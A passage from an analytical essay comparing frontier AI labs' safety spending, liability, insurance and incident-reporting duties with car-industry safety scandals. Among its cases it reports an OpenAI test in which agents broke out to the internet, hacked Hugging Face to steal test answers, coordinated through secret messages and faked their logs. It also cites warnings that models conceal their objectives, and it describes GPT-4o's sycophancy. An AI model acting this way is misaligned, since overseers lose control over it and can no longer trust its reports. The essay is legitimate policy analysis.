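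| The jury gives the lab a fifth of the blame | 20% | $3 billion |

A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of the worm by one percentage point would save society an expected $1 billion a year, but it would cut the lab's expected liability by only $30 million. The rule on financial losses could reduce that figure further. Punitive damages could raise it, as could state law that makes the lab pay the criminal's share.

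### What will insurers cover?

Insurers have sold labs only limited protection. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure lower. Even $300 million is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout thinks any one company could insure. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

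Insurers can spread the cost of many separate accidents, but a fault in one widely used model could hurt thousands of their customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 simultaneous losses caused by an AI provider's mistake.

Some insurers have therefore begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies:

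- **2025.** W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.
- **November 2025.** The Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its version.
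- **January 2026.** Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation.

These exclusions affect labs partly through their customers. A small business that has promised to cover a lab's legal losses may not be able to if its own insurer won't pay.

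Other insurers are willing to cover some of these risks. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, through the company Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. This cover suits losses from a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices much better than losses from a computer worm. Insurance may not be available at all for the worst conduct, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages.

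### How large is $1.5 billion?

Anthropic's copyright settlement received final approval in July 2026 ("Where US Courts Stand on AI Training", The Rio Times, November 2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading that November ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", Associated Press, November 2026). The settlement was less than a tenth of one percent of that value, equivalent to an $86 bill for somebody with $100,000.

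The settlement was a larger share of Anthropic's value when the company agreed to it in September 2025. Investors then valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so the settlement was about 0.8 percent of its value. It paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so losing in court could have cost Anthropic up to $72 billion, or 39 percent of its value at the time.

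Existing law can threaten a frontier lab when it sets a penalty for each violation and the violations are easy to count. Neither condition holds in suits over deaths. A company worth $1.75 trillion could pay about 7,200 verdicts as large as the $243 million that a Florida jury awarded against Tesla in 2025 over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. For deaths on that scale, the company's expected liability depends mostly on whether victims can win in court.

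### What happened to the claims against Character.AI?

Character.AI was much poorer. It was not a frontier lab, and by the end it was adapting models that others had published. But investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023, and in 2024 its founders and dozens of employees moved to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal between the companies (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The New York Times reported that most of Google's money was to buy out Character.AI's shareholders. Garcia sued weeks after the founders left.

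Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents victims, says Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four others on confidential terms. More cases followed, and when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating it. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that he cited high legal costs, investors' worries about litigation, and the company's struggle to become profitable.

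The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but the business was failing anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from Adams's declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. From January to August the company spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without the lawsuits.

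The bankruptcy immediately froze the pending suits against the company. Such claims join the company's other unsecured debts, which are often repaid at only a fraction of their value (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automatic stay*). States can generally continue enforcement cases, such as one Kentucky filed in January, but can't collect money judgments. Suits against other defendants can usually continue too.

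The families can't expect to recover from the buyer either. Character.ai proposed to sell its assets free and clear of claims, as it said in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice it published. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, signed a $10 million contract for the platform on 16 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale.

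An auction raised the price of Character.AI's app and ongoing business to just over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to the company's technology. The cash from both deals comes to $44.7 million, less than 2 percent of the $2.7 billion Google deal. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bankruptcy costs come out of the proceeds before ordinary creditors get anything.

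By 5 December the court had not yet approved the sale, and the hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The unsettled claims over users' deaths were still frozen, and nobody had decided what they were worth. Unless insurance covers the claims, the families will probably recover only part of any damages from Character.AI. Families who have also sued Google could still collect in full if they show that Google shares the blame.

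## How do frontier labs decide what to spend on safety?

Frontier labs mostly decide by testing what a model can do. If the tests suggest that it could, say, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the lab's own policy calls for stronger safeguards before release. No public document appears to show a frontier lab pricing the deaths or damage it expects from a model, as Edward Ivey priced burn deaths at GM. Cost still influences these decisions, because the policies have exceptions and executives with products to launch decide how to apply them.

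### What is known about the amounts

No frontier lab appears to publish a yearly total for safety investment, so outsiders have only partial figures. A total would be hard to define, since work that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Anthropic has given one of the clearest figures for what a safety measure costs to run. The company uses classifiers, small models that screen conversations, to block requests for help with biological weapons. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that on some models the classifiers made up close to 5 percent of the total cost of answering users. That figure doesn't include the cost of the researchers who built the classifiers or of customers giving up when a filter blocks a harmless question.

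In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power, pledging 20 percent of what it had "secured to date", over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The pledge didn't cover computing power OpenAI acquired later, so if its supply grew tenfold, the team's share would be 2 percent. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

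Headcount figures are just as incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had cut the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI from about 30 to about 16. His count left out people working on misuse or on ChatGPT's everyday behaviour. Some who left continued the same work elsewhere, as Leike did at Anthropic.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may well be true, and the number of days doesn't measure how much automated testing was done. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

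Independent groups grade the labs on their policies and published evidence, not their budgets, so a lab could double its safety budget without changing its grade. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a D to Meta and xAI. SaferAI, which rates how AI developers manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's newsletter. SaferAI made the first reduction because Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones.

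Anthropic probably isn't limited by cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A lab in that position can afford nearly any safety team it can recruit. It has much more trouble sparing computing power that could train the next model, or weeks in which rivals catch up. The published figures cover these two constraints least.

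### Thresholds instead of prices

In their safety frameworks, the labs explain how they will handle severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, is typical. Staff test each new model for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. If the model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

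OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses these numbers to choose which dangers to track. It doesn't multiply them by a probability or compare the result with the price of a safeguard, so the framework works more like a fixed limit than like the Hand formula.

A threshold has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It can also make a lab spend money before anyone has proved the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and misuse filters, although it had not yet established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. GM's engineers, by contrast, wanted "an acceptable business case" before changing a switch.

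But somebody still has to decide whether safeguards are adequate, and a threshold doesn't determine how much more to spend once they are. A lab can also change the threshold.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and OpenAI's equivalent policy all made some allowance for what other developers were doing.

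| Lab | Allowance in its 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" |
| Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
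| Meta | Its strictest threshold covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

These clauses rest on the sensible argument that a safeguard is worth its cost only if it prevents harm, and that it prevents little if a criminal can get the same help from another company's model. In the Hand formula's terms, the rival's model has already made harm likely, so the lab's own precaution hardly lowers P, the probability of harm.

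If every lab adopts such a clause, the most careless lab could set the standard for the rest. Suppose five labs have equally capable models, and a criminal needs only one without safeguards. The first lab to drop its safeguards creates nearly all of the danger, so the other four can then drop theirs and truthfully claim to have added almost none.

No clause in the table mentions cost, but a lab will use the exception only when a safeguard is losing it customers, computing power or time, because otherwise it has no reason to relax the safeguard. OpenAI limits the exception by promising to confirm that the risks have changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

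Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. According to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with regular risk reports, some outside review, and a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation. The timing is suggestive but can't show why the company made the change. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous page critical of Anthropic, adds that an appendix made some decisions about delay depend more on competitors' behaviour, but concedes that this doesn't prove bad faith.

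### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, for its stock market listing. Securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason to mention anything that might cost investors money. Anthropic's description of its risks took 69,800 words, about 30 percent of the filing.

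Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats harms such as rogue AI agents and lost jobs only as possible costs to Anthropic. This is understandable, since a prospectus exists to tell investors about their own risks, and Chakravorti asks for a second document covering the risks to everyone else. Still, Anthropic has published a very long account of the private costs and nothing comparable on the social costs. It also lists its public statements about AI's dangers as a legal risk, warning that they "may be used against us in litigation".

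Anthropic told investors that a severe incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover the harm (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic was describing the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for all the harm it causes.

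The filing also describes safety measures as a commercial risk. Anthropic said it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if testing shows that more work is needed, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company also acknowledged that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability" to develop safety measures. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes its admission that its existing safeguards are "incomplete". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic nevertheless played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

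Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance profit against other aims. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Public benefit corporation status gives directors room to approve safety spending that lowers profits. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis. Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than the company's advisers thought it was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

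But they would not have had to act on it. Delaware law doesn't specify how directors should weigh profit against public benefit, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Directors must consider the interests of people injured by an AI model, but those people can't sue them for doing so badly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

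### Scam advertisements at Meta

The closest thing to a Pinto-style calculation at a company that builds frontier models concerns Meta's advertising, not its models. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, based on Meta's internal documents. They show that in late 2024 staff estimated that about 10 percent of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

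According to a calculation in one document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, a seventh of what these advertisements earned in a year. In another document, from early 2025, staff wrote that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million for the first half of the year.

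Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10 percent estimate rough and too inclusive, and said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue forecast and was not a hard limit. He also said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. The documents also contained plans to reduce the share of revenue from scams.

Even with those qualifications, the November 2024 comparison resembles the popular story about the Pinto more than Ford's real memo does, since the memo priced deaths at their cost to society. Meta's staff compared the company's income with its likely penalties and left out the money lost by people who fell for the scams. Meta's AI researchers work for executives who have seen this done, though the comparison doesn't show that the researchers make decisions this way.

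### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the best recent example of a lab giving up time for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American labs "are rarely more than a few months apart".

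Anthropic has not published what it expects the delay to cost. A rough upper estimate is possible from Mowshowitz's figures, which put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. Suppose the delay pushed all of that growth back by six of the quarter's thirteen weeks. Revenue in any quarter would then be lower by

1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16 percent

or about $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level, and $10.6 billion over a year. Much of that revenue would have gone on costs. At Anthropic's 11 percent adjusted operating margin, the lost profit would be about $1.2 billion, though it would be more if the company had to keep paying for computing power that it wasn't using.

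A company that cared only about its own money and was worth about $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic is, could justify losing $1.2 billion to lower the chance of losing the whole company by 0.07 percentage points, or $10.6 billion to lower it by 0.6 points. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Someone who believes that could easily think six weeks of work on security and alignment worthwhile, although his estimate covers every developer's AI and the work mainly reduces the risk from one company's.

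The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, was less impressed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters think is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its other research during the six weeks. The forecasters expect more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. They estimate that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

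If the forecasters are right, the upper estimate of Anthropic's costs is much too high, because the delay would hardly postpone the profitable capabilities either. But their forecast of two to three days doesn't measure the delay's main benefit. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment before training begins.

Some readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and had later stages of training to do anyway. Another replied that a sham would be so egregious that an insider would expose it. A third pointed to other sacrifices Anthropic was making, including moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Anthropic has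 also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and would be well placed to check.

The delay is evidence against Mowshowitz's conclusion, drawn from the prospectus a month earlier, that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic deserves credit for waiting, because it had dropped its binding commitment to pause nine months before and its policy no longer required it to wait. But another such delay will depend on the same few people choosing it again.

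### Do the carmakers' incentives apply?

Launch deadlines affect what labs spend on safety. Ford rushed the Pinto, and the Raine family alleges that OpenAI shortened its tests of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google. A lab may feel this pressure more than a carmaker, because a model can lose its lead within months. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. According to the news site The State of AI, a former Anthropic employee named Coxon told a newspaper that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. But labs do sometimes delay a launch for safety reasons. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted more safety tests and could not take the weights back afterwards.

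GM's engineers classed a dangerous switch as an inconvenience, and in April 2025 OpenAI similarly treated testers' unease about a GPT-4o update as a matter of taste, not a reason to block the launch. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them to an unhealthy degree. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off before the launch. The company went ahead because it had no specific test for excessive agreement, its other results looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. It later recognized that such a model could endanger people by validating their doubts or urging them to act on impulse.

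OpenAI's repair was very different from GM's. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and said it would treat behaviour problems in a model as reasons to block future launches. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone overnight, without a recall, which removes much of the financial motive for keeping the milder label, at least once the problem is obvious.

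Nobody at GM was responsible for fixing the ignition switch problem, and committees passed it to one another for years. Frontier labs have clearer lines of responsibility on paper. OpenAI's leaders decide whether safeguards are adequate, and Anthropic has a designated officer for its scaling policy. The greater danger at a lab is that the person responsible for the safety decision is also responsible for the launch.

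Both companies have tried to put somebody above that person. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the vote. The trust also nominates the seventh, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis notes that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Experts quoted in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) doubt that the trust will be an important check. The founders' votes do help safety in one way, because they make it hard for impatient shareholders to punish the founders for a costly delay.

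OpenAI's experience is discouraging. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days. The directors most concerned with safety then lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers eventually left. Fried, who studies such corporate guardians (Fortune, 2026), concludes that "overall safety has been harmed" by their attempt to protect it. That is hard to prove, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had not dismissed Altman. Directors elsewhere, though, have probably learned that removing a successful chief executive is very difficult.

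Finally, companies know what a precaution costs but can't see the accidents it prevents. This problem is at least as serious for labs as it was for carmakers. Carmakers could run a crash test to see whether a shield protected a fuel tank. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The benefit of alignment work could therefore become harder to demonstrate as the work becomes more important.

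Amodei argues that safety brings a company visible benefits. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In the best-documented case, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company lost government business but gained a reputation for meaning what it says, which may help it recruit. Better protection for model weights is less likely to improve its reputation, because outsiders will notice it only if it fails.

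## Have AI developers withheld safety information?

Cruise, a robotaxi company that GM mostly owned, admitted in 2024 that it had given the federal car regulator a false crash report. No court appears to have found that a frontier lab did anything similar. But the labs have weaker reporting duties than Cruise had, and can legally withhold a lot of safety information.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

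The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording that showed it, but technical trouble kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report, which had to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and again omitted the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the recording the same day but never corrected the report's text, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

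Cruise's conduct looks less calculated than Toyota's cancelled pedal repair, because a company determined to hide the dragging would probably not have handed over video of it. But Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge that it had supplied a false record intending to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. An official who read the report without watching the video would have thought the crash ended when the car first stopped.

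NHTSA had fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* notes. In November the company agreed to pay prosecutors another $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, and to set up a safety compliance programme. The $2 million in penalties was a small part of the crash's consequences for Cruise. California had revoked its permit, the company had suspended driverless operations nationwide, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis that December. Frontier labs don't face the threat of losing a permit, because an American company needs no licence to train or release a model.

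Cruise's one-day reporting deadline also had a better trigger than the five-day rule for defects. A crash triggers the one-day deadline whatever the company thinks caused it, whereas GM could spend 20 months deciding whether its ignition switch was a safety defect before the five-day deadline began.

### Tesla's lost and found data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

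The lawyers for Benavides's family and Angulo asked for the data the car had recorded, and Tesla said it did not have it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer, and that Tesla found a copy on its own servers, where the car had sent it within minutes of the crash. Tesla's lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had done nothing improper, which may be true. The plaintiffs could prove Tesla wrong only because the damaged car's computer still existed, and a chatbot's users own nothing comparable.

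That month a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of American reporting, puts the award at $243 million, with about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much of the $200 million, if any, was meant to punish Tesla for the missing data.

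Tesla appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they consider the limit under Florida law. The effect of that limit could depend on whether the court triples Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation or the total of about $129 million. Tripling Tesla's share would cut the punitive award by more than a third, to about $129 million. If the court used the total, the limit would be $387 million and the award would not change. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

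In another Florida case, the family of a 19-year-old killed in a Tesla has asked a state court to sanction Tesla by ending the case in the family's favour. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports the family's claim that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

### What must a frontier lab report?

American frontier labs have had reporting duties only since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

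*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify the authorities within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The bill itself calls timely reporting "essential" to keeping public authorities informed of emerging risks.

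| | Carmakers | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety framework** | No, but makers certify that cars meet federal standards | Yes | Yes |
| **What starts the clock** | The maker determines that a safety defect exists | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| **Deadline** | Five working days | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours |
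| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes, plus a possible share of the fine | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | Apparently none of its own |
| **Maximum penalty** | More than $100 million for a related series of violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's reporting deadline has the same weakness as the five-day rule because it runs from the company's own determination, as Governor Kathy Hochul described it when signing the act. California's runs from discovery, which is harder to delay, but a developer still has to decide whether what it has discovered must be reported.

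The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarizes as incidents that injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. None of the car defects would have come close to that threshold, because GM's switch and Takata's airbags killed people one or two at a time. SB 53 does count a single death if the developer has lost control of a model or someone has stolen its weights, but Adam Raine's suicide after months of talking to ChatGPT, as his parents describe it, fits neither case. Carmakers, by contrast, must include every death claim in their early warning reports to NHTSA, whichever part is to blame.

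A legislature can reasonably write one law for catastrophes and leave other harms to the courts. But catastrophes are rare, so the state will receive few reports and will have trouble learning from the smaller failures that often come first. SB 53's closest equivalent to a carmaker's routine quarterly report is a regular summary of the lab's own assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Those assessments could be very useful, but the lab decides what is in them.

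Outsiders won't see either kind of report because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that lawmakers and the governor can see the incident reports, but that their copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a security hole could help hackers. But Schwartz could correct the popular story about the Pinto only because crash data and court records were public. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

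Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed which whistleblowers the law protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. Whistleblowers in the car industry also have a financial reason to come forward. In 2021, NHTSA paid a former Hyundai engineer more than $24 million for information about late recalls.

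SB 53's penalties are tiny for the companies it covers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends the law's approach as a first step. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and then checks it. NHTSA had similar powers to check carmakers' early warning reports, but never used them. Ziosi accepts that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

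### An incident the law did not cover

SB 53's first real test came in the summer of 2026. During an internal test at OpenAI in June and July, AI agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they had been set. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

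OpenAI made this public in July. On August 10 a state emergency official told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. A model deceiving its developer can also count as a critical safety incident, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The faked logs arguably qualified, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, not their honesty. The Office of Emergency Services took a narrower view. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

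European law may be broader. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable in the EU, though similar incidents in the future may not be.

No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public, and because the reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether any lab has filed one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and had served the company with a subpoena by October 2, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta's public statement was about whether OpenAI is legally responsible for cyberattacks by its models, not whether it failed to report them. Duball also cites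 reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and other developers.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is running for Congress and has an interest in being proved right, but SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

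In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals, which are still recommendations, appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include reports on a wider range of incidents, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

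### Letting the evaluators in

Most of what the public knows about the hack comes from OpenAI and the outside investigators it chose. Unlike Takata, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, research organizations that study AI risks, to investigate. In late August, METR published a detailed report that included the embarrassing findings about secret messages and faked logs.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, even though it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. GM let Valukas examine these same questions about its ignition switch. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show what OpenAI's managers knew in May or whether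 they should have stopped the tests.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

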